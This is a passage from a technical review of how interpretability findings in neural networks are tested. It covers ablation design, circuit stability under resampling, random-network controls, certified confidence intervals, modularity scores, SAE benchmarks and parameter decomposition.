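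Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already found a similar problem when they tried to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They corrupted the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" either by adding random noise to the tower's name or by replacing the name with "The Colosseum". They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how far the answer "Paris" recovered. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers, but the peak was hardly visible when the name was swapped. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped name.

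Noise also made one attention head look harmful on the indirect-object task, although earlier work had shown that it helps. The head normally detects repeated names, and the noise largely destroyed this behaviour. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping in realistic words instead. They also recommend measuring the logit difference, because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swapping words gave a sharper peak than noise did, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to older results.

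Even with a fixed design, faithfulness can depend heavily on the threshold for admitting features to a circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for its circuits. Admitting more features brought the score closer to 1, but only slowly, and sometimes it moved further away.

The choice of which connections to include in the test can also change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many researchers find a circuit made of particular connections but then test it with all the outgoing connections of every component in it. For one set of connections in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, including all the outgoing connections raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A benchmark like MIB makes scores comparable by fixing such choices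 for everyone, but it can't show whether a result would hold under different ones. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the test with at least one other reasonable design.

### Networks that compensate for damage

An ablation can also mislead because the rest of the system reacts to it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed this in zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They studied Nif, a small brain area that sends signals to HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the song. When they destroyed Nif permanently in five birds, the birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. But when they silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds, which on its own would suggest that Nif is essential to the song.

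To find out why, Otchy and colleagues recorded HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost most of Nif on that side, HVC's activity dropped at once and some of the songs lost their normal structure. The songs were reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third. HVC could produce the song without Nif, but it needed time to adjust to the sudden loss of input.

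The same thing happened in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of their motor cortex ruined the timing, but rats that had lost the area permanently still had the skill when researchers first tested them days later, with no practice in between.

A permanent lesion can make a brain area look less important than it is. In primates, the frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus can each trigger eye movements. Bell and Bultitude report that animals that lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble with eye movements, while animals that lose both have lasting trouble. How important neurons appear can also depend on when researchers test the animal. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds whose songs took 30 to 90 days to recover after researchers permanently muted many of the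 inhibitory neurons in HVC.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the finches with language models. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, and this self-repair varies in amount from input to input. The model's weights don't change, so the repair happens within a single run rather than over days.

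Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the model's preference for the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, a backup head that normally adds nothing now adds 1.5, so the preference falls by only 0.5 and the ablated head looks unimportant. If the researcher also holds the later heads at their normal outputs, the preference falls by the full 2.0. The 0.5 measures how much the model depends on the head, and the 2.0 measures how much the head normally contributes. Researchers should state which of the two they are reporting.

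Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, while silencing Nif made that area look more important than it is. Ablation in a network can also exaggerate a component's importance, because an unusual replacement value can disrupt later components that would have worked without the ablated one. Hu and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what operation a component performs, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. In the finches, the recordings from HVC provided such a check by showing that silencing Nif had disturbed another area.

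### Circuits that change with the sample

Researchers usually search for a circuit once, on one set of examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested what happens when they repeat the search. They ran edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. The models had to identify indirect objects, match verbs to their subjects, and complete a range of years with a later year.

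For the main test, they drew 100 new datasets from each original one, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. This is the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. These are the averages over all models and tasks:

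| What changed between searches | Overlap (J) | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the original examples the dataset contains | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New examples from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Rewording of the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same examples changed the circuits more than using new examples did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly stable while the exact connections vary with sampling noise. However, the rows aren't fully comparable because the rewording test left out the verb task.

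Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When each connection's effect in GPT-2 was measured exactly, by patching it, the effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) varied more, often by more than their average size.

The settings of the search mattered even more in some cases. On the task with years, two variants of EAP found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in the same Llama model. The circuits shared only 3 connections, so J = 3/(28 + 10 − 3) = 0.086. J is low partly because the circuits differ in size, and it would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Each circuit's output disagreed with the model's on about a fifth of the inputs, so their scores are no reason to prefer either one.

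The evidence is weaker where the circuits were poor explanations of the model, because poor explanations are likely to be unstable anyway. On indirect objects, the circuits from this Llama model had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Their own average of 0.56 is well below that.

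### Different circuits for one mechanism

If a search keeps finding different circuits, the model may be using different mechanisms, or several sets of connections may capture the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to try to find out which. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The task stays the same whether the words are common or rare. They ran the search three times on each of four bands of word frequency and a mixture, in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

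The models did not appear to have special circuitry for rare words, although two findings had suggested it. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were larger. The researchers took the connections that the search had selected for only one band and added them to the connections common to all the circuits. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own band, but these raised accuracy on other inputs by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, swapping internal states between bands also gave the expected output at least 94% of the time.

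Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Repeated searches on the same band support their view. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' data as on its own.

A test that finds no difference may be too crude to detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their procedure detected the difference. One result still looks like specialisation. In the largest model, circuits found on common words reached only 72% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found on rare words reached 92% on common words. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That explanation is plausible, because on a second task, where those circuits were not consistently larger, the gap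 was usually reversed.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the opposite problem, a single circuit that serves many tasks. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science, with 1,000 examples of each task. For each example, they selected the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and once with single neurons.

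To measure whether a circuit is specific to its task, they ablated it and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. These are the results for EAP with averaged slopes:

| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 89% | 0.7 percentage points |
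| Single neurons | 4% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but served almost any task. For most tasks, ablating them did more damage than ablating the same number and type of random components, so they would pass an ordinary test of necessity. Only comparing them with other tasks' circuits showed how general they were. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recurred from example to example.

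The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Two methods for scoring components found circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one of those methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. The contrast between components and neurons held for both methods, and also when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

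Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections in circuits for a single task vary a lot, while Li and Subramani found that the components are consistent. Both findings can be true, because two circuits can use the same heads and connect them differently. Both studies indicate that overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits work the same way, since circuits with little overlap can do the same computation and unrelated tasks can share most of a circuit.

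Li and Subramani call the neuron circuits inconsistent, but the neurons selected for different examples could be interchangeable, like the connections in the copying task. Testing this would require trying one example's neurons on another.

### Finding structure in a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

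*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but a decoder trained on the random model's activations could also predict the sentiment fairly well, which is harder to dismiss.

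This second result need not be a fluke, because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and a word like "dull" helps to predict a negative review. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to recognise sentiment. Comparing the decoder with the same decoder on a random network can expose this mistake, which a comparison with guessing would miss. The weight-scrambling check for saliency maps works in a similar way, and other researchers have found plausible SAE features and causal explanations in random networks too.

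The comparison can be a formal test. The researcher makes B randomised copies of the network, applies the whole method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. The test often takes little computation, because several kinds of randomisation need no retraining and at most one extra run. The researcher can replace the weights in one block, rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels. These test different things. For example, randomising the whole network shows whether training mattered, while shuffling the labels shows whether the method would find a pattern even where there is none.

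Comparing a circuit with random circuits inside the same trained network, as Li and Subramani did, is a separate test of whether the selected components matter more than others. A good result on one comparison doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests a low bar. They can rule out an explanation that fits a random network equally well, but they don't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network. When a network has redundant pathways, more data of the same kind won't settle the question. Researchers need interventions for which the explanations predict different results, and if they can't find any, they should report all the remaining explanations.

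### Confidence guarantees

A causal score is an average over a sample of interventions, so it has a margin of error, which researchers often don't report. Many also check the score as results come in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a procedure that accounts for this kind of stopping.

The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then samples from them and scores each result from 0 to 1. The procedure returns an interval that, with 95% probability, contains the true average score at every point in the experiment. The researcher can therefore check the interval as often as they like and stop as soon as its lower end passes a target such as 0.90. The guarantee also holds if the researcher samples more heavily from interventions that seem likely to fail,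 as long as the calculation reweights the results to match the declared mix.

A simple version of the procedure uses only the number of runs and the range of possible scores. A faster version also uses how much the scores vary. For every possible average m, it imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong:

money after n runs = product over runs t of [1 + λₜ × (scoreₜ − m)]

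Here λₜ is the size and direction of the bet, which the gambler fixes before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The procedure therefore rules out any m for which the money reaches 20. When the scores hardly vary, it rules out wrong values of m quickly.

In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a classifier of handwritten digits by merging its 512 hidden units into 256. The simple version of the method needed 1,219 runs to certify that the two networks agreed at least 90% of the time under the declared interventions, and the faster version needed 93. For a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2, the numbers were 1,875 and 102. Overall, the faster version reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. That reduction is relative to the simple version, not to common practice, which offers no guarantee. In a separate check,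 the faster version's intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the setup. The lowest figure is slightly below the 95% guaranteed in the main experiments.

The guarantee applies only to the declared interventions. The simplified classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 56% of the time when that chance was 50%. Different ways of measuring disagreement gave similar results at the lower swap rates but clearly different results at 50%.

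Several different explanations can also earn a certified score. In GPT-2, circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all passed the 0.90 mark. A researcher who tries many circuits and reports the best needs to allow a smaller chance of error for each one. With 50 circuits, a simple correction lowers the allowed chance from 5% to 0.1% per circuit. An explanation can have a high average score and still fail on rare inputs, which take far more runs to find.

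### What to report with a causal score

Faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy are established scores, but the checks on them are mostly proposals, and no common reporting standard exists. The evidence so far supports reporting at least the following:

- the behaviour and inputs that the claim covers, and every choice in the design of the ablation
- the score under at least one other reasonable design
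- a confidence interval, with the number of circuits the researcher tried and the rule for stopping
- how much the circuit changes when the researcher resamples the data, and whether the different versions work on each other's inputs
- the scores of random circuits of the same size, circuits for other tasks and randomised networks
- any other explanations that fit equally well

Suppose a researcher reports a circuit of 60 connections that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2. When all other connections take their values from prompts with the names swapped, the circuit recovers 0.85 of the model's preference for the right name, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.88. When they take average values instead, it recovers 0.70. The circuits found in 100 resampled datasets have a low average overlap of 0.65, but each works almost as well on the examples used to find the others. Random circuits of the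 same size recover 0.04, and the same search on 20 randomised networks never finds a circuit that recovers more than 0.10. The researcher tried eight circuits and widened the interval to allow for that. The claim covers how the model chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

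## Measuring modularity

Modularity scores measure how separate the parts of a network are. A circuit can do well on every causal test and still be hard to work with. If its components also do other jobs, nobody can study or change one without disturbing the rest of the network. Separation therefore matters for repairing a system and for assigning blame, for example to one agent among several.

### Is the network modular, or only the explanation?

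A modularity score depends both on whether the network has separate parts, or modules, and on whether the method finds them. A low score may mean that the network has no modules or that the method missed them, while a high score may mean that the method imposed modules on a network that has none.

Researchers need control networks to tell these cases apart. Suppose a benchmark has 20 networks, ten with two modules each and ten with none. A method that always reports two modules finds every real module, but it is wrong about half of the networks and should score no better than chance. If the benchmark contained only the ten modular networks, the method would get a perfect score.

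Researchers can train such controls. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes small networks that learned a task made of four independent functions. Their connections separated into groups when the noise added to each neuron grew with the neuron's activity, but not when the noise had a constant size. The same task can therefore produce networks with modular or non-modular connections.

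A benchmark can also check whether the modules depend on each other in the right way. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) matches modules from trained networks to the known steps of a task, then compares the links between modules with the links between steps. One of its scores counts only links between steps that both have a matching module, so a method could miss most of the modules and still score well on it.

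### Counting connections

The standard structural measure comes from network science. Graph modularity, Q, compares the connections inside each module with the number expected by chance. *Discrete Heat Kernels on Simplicial Complexes* (2025) gives it in this form:

Q = sum over modules k of (eₖ − aₖ²)

Here eₖ is the share of all connections that lie inside module k, and aₖ is the share of all connection ends that belong to it. If the ends were joined at random, about aₖ² of all connections would lie inside the module.

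For example, a network of two triangles joined by one connection has six nodes and seven connections. If each triangle is a module, it contains three of the connections and half of the connection ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one module gives 0, and making each node its own module gives −0.17, so neither trivial division scores well. The maximum Q is 1, and most real networks fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

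This measure suits neural networks poorly. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) used the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the division with the highest Q. Because each input feeds many neurons and connections run only between neighbouring layers, the algorithm returned modules that covered too few layers to describe a whole computation.

They proposed a second measure, module isolation:

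I = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

W_int is the total size of the weights inside the module, and W_ext is the total size of the weights that cross its boundary. A module with 12 units of weight inside and 3 crossing the boundary has an isolation of 12/15 = 0.8. The score for a whole division is the average over its modules. Soligo and colleagues set this score to 0 if there is only one module, because otherwise treating the whole network as one module would give a perfect 1.

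Under that rule, a researcher can still raise the score by merging modules. Suppose four groups of neurons, A to D, each have 9 units of weight on their internal connections. Connections between A and B have 3 units, those between C and D have 3, and those between B and C have 1. The average isolation of the four groups is 0.72. If the researcher merges A with B and C with D, each merged module has 21 units inside and 1 crossing its boundary, so isolation rises to 0.95, even if A and B have unrelated functions.

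Soligo and colleagues therefore also check whether the neurons in a module are active together. They divide the neurons a second time, by how strongly their activations correlate, and measure how well the two divisions agree. Their algorithm starts from the Louvain modules and merges neighbouring modules as long as this increases the sum of isolation and agreement. It raised isolation by 17% and agreement by 34% compared with the standard algorithm. Some gain is unsurprising because the algorithm optimises these two quantities.

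The modules' functions are better evidence. The networks steered agents through small grids, and the method found separate modules for moving along each axis. Soligo and colleagues then changed weights in the trained networks to confirm these functions. In one task the agent had to go to one of two keys, and both modules kept using the input that identified the right key, because each needed it. However, these networks are weak evidence about ordinary ones, because they had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons and training had pushed them towards modularity by penalising long connections.

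### Small overlap and preserved meaning

Another structural measure is how many units two parts share. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, use the overlap ratio, the Jaccard index from the comparison of circuits applied to units instead of connections. They also require that the parts together still behave like the original network. For each class a classifier can choose, they copy the network and learn which neurons the copy can do without. The smaller copies then classify inputs together by choosing the class with the highest score.

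Lee and colleagues compare the result with the original on the 20% of inputs where the original's top two classes were closest, since a small change is most likely to alter the answer there. To pass, the copies must disagree with the original on no more than 10% of these inputs, allowing for sampling error. No two copies may overlap by more than 0.5, and each must drop at least 30% of the units.

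These are the results for BERT, a language model, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes:

| How the researchers chose the parts | Disagreement on close cases | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection, all neurons equal at the start | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Learned selection, large weights favoured at the start | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Standard pruning of single weights | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Standard pruning of whole neurons | 0.38 | 0.99 |
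| Pruning of neurons that carry little information about the class | 0.35 | 0.87 |

Pruning single weights gave the lowest disagreement, but it produced 14 nearly identical copies of one network. Judged by behaviour alone, this would be the best division in the table. By contrast, cutting the network into random pieces that share nothing gives an overlap of 0 but useless predictions.

Only the first row passes both tests, and its overlap of 0.36 is close to what chance would give. Each copy keeps half of the units, and two random halves overlap by about a third (a quarter of the units are in both, and three quarters are in at least one). The overlap therefore shows that the copies aren't duplicates of each other, but not that they are more separate than random selections would be.

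The same procedure failed on a second language task, sorting news stories into four classes, where disagreement was 0.21. It also failed on two image classifiers. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can largely be divided this way and that vision models often can't. The evidence for that general difference is thin, because the procedure succeeded on only one of the two language tasks.

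### Double dissociation as a number

Connections and shared units are indirect evidence, since modularity is about what happens to one job when someone disturbs another. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) accordingly reports structural and functional modularity as separate scores. A double dissociation tests function directly. Neuroscientists have long used it as a yes-or-no test, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn it into an index:

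DDI = smaller targeted loss − larger collateral loss, or 0 if this is negative

The targeted loss is how far accuracy on a task falls after the part assigned to it is ablated. The collateral loss is how far accuracy on the other task falls.

One experiment used ten small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry an internal state forward. Each network received noisy signals about motion and colour and had to report one of them, depending on a cue. Saha and colleagues divided the internal state into a motion part, a colour part and a remainder, with these average accuracies:

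| Ablated part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion part | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour part | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The targeted losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral losses are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The index is above 0 only if each ablation does more damage to its own task than to the other task, whereas specificity scores one part at a time.

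The index can approach 1 in principle, but it can't here because there are only two possible answers. A network that guesses is still right half of the time, so accuracy can fall by only about 0.37. The result is about three quarters of that limit. In the last row, ablating the remainder lowers accuracy by about 0.15 on both tasks, so the two tasks also depend on something they share.

### Parts that are not groups of neurons

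A network can keep two jobs separate even if every neuron takes part in both. In the addition example from the discussion of interchange interventions, two neurons each carried a mixture of two variables, but the variables lay along separate directions. Saha and colleagues search for parts at three levels:

- **Units:** each part is a group of whole neurons.
- **Rotation:** each part is a set of directions, all at right angles to each other.
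- **General linear map:** the directions can meet at other angles, and the map can also stretch or shrink the space, within a limit.

At each level, Saha and colleagues use training to look for a division in which one part contains enough information for the first task and another part enough for the second. They then run the network on new trials and set one part to zero at every time step. In the motion and colour networks, groups of neurons and rotations both had an index near 0, and only the general linear map separated the tasks.

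The main experiment revisited a 2019 finding by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues, who had trained recurrent networks on many small cognitive tasks at once. They found that whether the networks developed groups of specialised neurons depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. The groups developed with a function called softplus but not with tanh, which levels off at both ends.

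Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 such tasks and tested two that have no computation in common. In the first, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the second it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. By their measure, 74% of the neurons in softplus networks specialised in one of these tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks. These are the indices:

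| How the parts were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons sorted by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best regrouping of neurons that training found | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The last two rows show that the tanh network has modules for these tasks, though they are less separate than in the softplus network. A researcher who examined only neurons would conclude that the tanh network has none. Both networks may be more modular than the scores indicate, because training evidently didn't find the best linear map. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, but for softplus the learned map scored lower than the learned rotation.

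A flexible search could also create a separation that the network doesn't have. As a control, Saha and colleagues applied the same method to two pairs of tasks that share their main computation. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. In the other, it made the same comparison in both tasks, but in one it also had to ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the general linear map never got an index above 0.052 for these pairs.

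In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. This is good evidence that the dissociations are not an artefact of using linear maps.

Another comparison shows why the test needs ablation. An older method finds the single direction from which the motion signal can best be decoded. That direction explained 77% of the variation, but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

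### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues report similar separations in larger models, between the content and style of images and between the grammar and meaning of sentences. The abstract describes these as ablation results too, but the tests in the main text use retrieval, which is weaker evidence.

One experiment on images combined 100 photographs with 100 painting styles to make 10,000 test images. It then found each image's nearest neighbours in the content part and the style part of a model's internal state. If the two parts are well separated, neighbours in the style part share a style and neighbours in the content part share a scene.

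In Swin-Base, an image classifier, the general linear map produced a style part with 16 times as many same-style neighbours as the content part. The content part had 5.3 times as many same-scene neighbours as the style part. With rotations these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with groups of neurons they were about 1, which means no separation. Most other vision models followed the same pattern, but the ResNet family barely separated content from style at any level.

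The test on sentences compared neighbours with the same grammar and neighbours with the same meaning. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the meaning part retrieved 6% as many matches in grammar as the grammar part did, and the grammar part retrieved 34% as many matches in meaning as the meaning part did.

The controls again gave the right results. Maps trained on random labels separated nothing. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate what an image of a digit shows from which digit it is, and the method failed. This separation is impossible because the first determines the second. One reason for caution is that some of the maps for Swin-Base stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, though the separation also appeared with maps that stretched directions much less unevenly.

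Like decoding, retrieval can't show whether the model uses the information. Saha and colleagues point out that someone still needs to remove the content part and check whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

### Comparing responses to interventions

A different functional score starts from interventions on the input. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, study networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They change one property of the image at a time, such as its colour, and record how much each neuron in a layer changes. The score is

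M = 1 − average of |ρᵢⱼ| over all pairs of interventions

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the changes that interventions i and j cause. If changing colour, shape and size gives correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.3 and M is 0.7.

M is better understood as a measure of whether interventions produce different patterns of change. Roy and colleagues interpret a high M as a sign that different interventions affect largely separate sets of neurons, but M can be high even when the sets are identical. If one intervention changes four neurons by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another changes them by +1, −1, +1 and −1, the correlation is 0 and M is at its maximum of 1, although both interventions affect every neuron. If instead one raises only the first two neurons by 1 and the other raises only the last two by 1, the correlation is −1 and M is 0, although they have no neuron in common.

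The team used the score in 90 training runs with six types of autoencoder and five sets of images. Their follow-up, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), reports that circuits are about 50% less modular in autoencoders for tables of data than in autoencoders for images. A typical score for one kind of data is therefore a poor basis for judging scores for another.

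### Can someone change SAE features separately?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn how to divide a model's activations into parts, called features. *SAEBench* (2025), an established SAE benchmark, includes several tests of whether these features are separate.

One test is spurious correlation removal. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it with an example in which researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers then ablate the SAE features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

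score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_best − A_biased)

A_biased is the classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. If these are 0.60, 0.81 and 0.95, the score is 0.21/0.35 = 0.6. If the features for gender also carried information about professions, ablating them would remove information the classifier needs, and the score would be lower.

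Targeted probe perturbation extends this to many classes, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains. For example, researchers train a classifier for each profession and ablate the features tied to one profession. The classifier for that profession should get worse while the others stay the same. This resembles a double dissociation, but it measures damage to classifiers that the researchers added, and the language model itself might not use the ablated features.

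SAEBench also includes RAVEL, which does test the model's own answers. It gives separate scores for changing one fact (cause) and leaving others alone (isolation). *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average overall score of 0.717 for five SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds, with a cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736. Changing everything or nothing gives about 0.5 overall, so these features are partly but far from fully separate.

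Like the nearly identical copies in the BERT experiment, an SAE can preserve a model's behaviour without having separate features, so good predictions alone are not evidence of a good division. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compares ordinary SAEs with "end-to-end" ones, which learn to preserve the model's final output. The two kinds had similar effects on the model's predictions, but the end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on RAVEL and on both tests with added classifiers.

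Two common faults make features hard to use as modules. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for elephants may include the colour grey, so the feature for grey doesn't activate when the text is about an elephant. Ablating the grey feature would then fail to remove the colour from text about elephants. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so the number of parts depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. SAEBench measures both faults with a task about the first letters of words.

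The benchmark's coverage is narrow. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the two tests with added classifiers each use only two datasets, and that RAVEL's default questions are specific to Gemma-2-2B. All these tests also use concepts that people chose in advance, so they can't detect whether an SAE has separated parts that nobody thought to name.

### Dividing the weights

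Features describe a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights that do the computing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is a recent proposal. It approximates each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads how far the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes a corresponding amount along another direction, u. A piece can span several attention heads. For every token of text, a small extra network estimates how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. Training aims for four properties:

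- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Few pieces are important for any one token.
- Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third property is much stricter than the usual circuit test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose one piece adds 2 to the score of a word and another subtracts 2. Removing both doesn't change the score, so the usual test would leave both out of the circuit. But removing either one alone shifts the score by 2, so VPD has to count both as important.

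This strictness also rules out a trivial division, in which each sentence in the training data has its own piece. That piece reproduces the model's answer to its sentence and is unimportant everywhere else. With all the other pieces switched off, the division would copy the model's answers perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. When some of the unimportant pieces stay on, they interfere and make the output wrong.

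Trying every combination is infeasible, so training uses some random ablations and some chosen by an optimiser, which searches for the combination of unimportant pieces whose removal damages the output most.

### How well the pieces hold up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method had 38,912 pieces available and used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 important ones per token. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. To give the differences a scale, they also looked up how much of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss:

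| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces together | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece scaled by its estimated importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The model still writes similar text in the last two rows but has lost some of its ability, so the supposedly unimportant pieces contribute something.

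The decomposition fails when an optimiser searches long enough for a combination of "unimportant" pieces whose ablation changes the output. The KL divergence between the outputs of the ablated and original models was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, which means that some combination of these pieces controls the output almost completely. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but not perfect robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference between pieces that play no real part in the computation. They don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

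Transcoders imitate a layer of the network using sparse features. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting the parts. This setup gave VPD an advantage, because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer separately. VPD's lead disappeared when all the methods had the same training goal, though it performed better when the test conditions differed from those in training.

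The clearest difference was in feature splitting. As Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The researcher's choice of size therefore no longer determines how many pieces are in use, although a stable count doesn't prove that they are the right ones.

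In another test, a language model had to spot the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same piece or feature. It did about as well with VPD's pieces as with features from ordinary transcoders, once the test left out texts on which a piece had very low importance.

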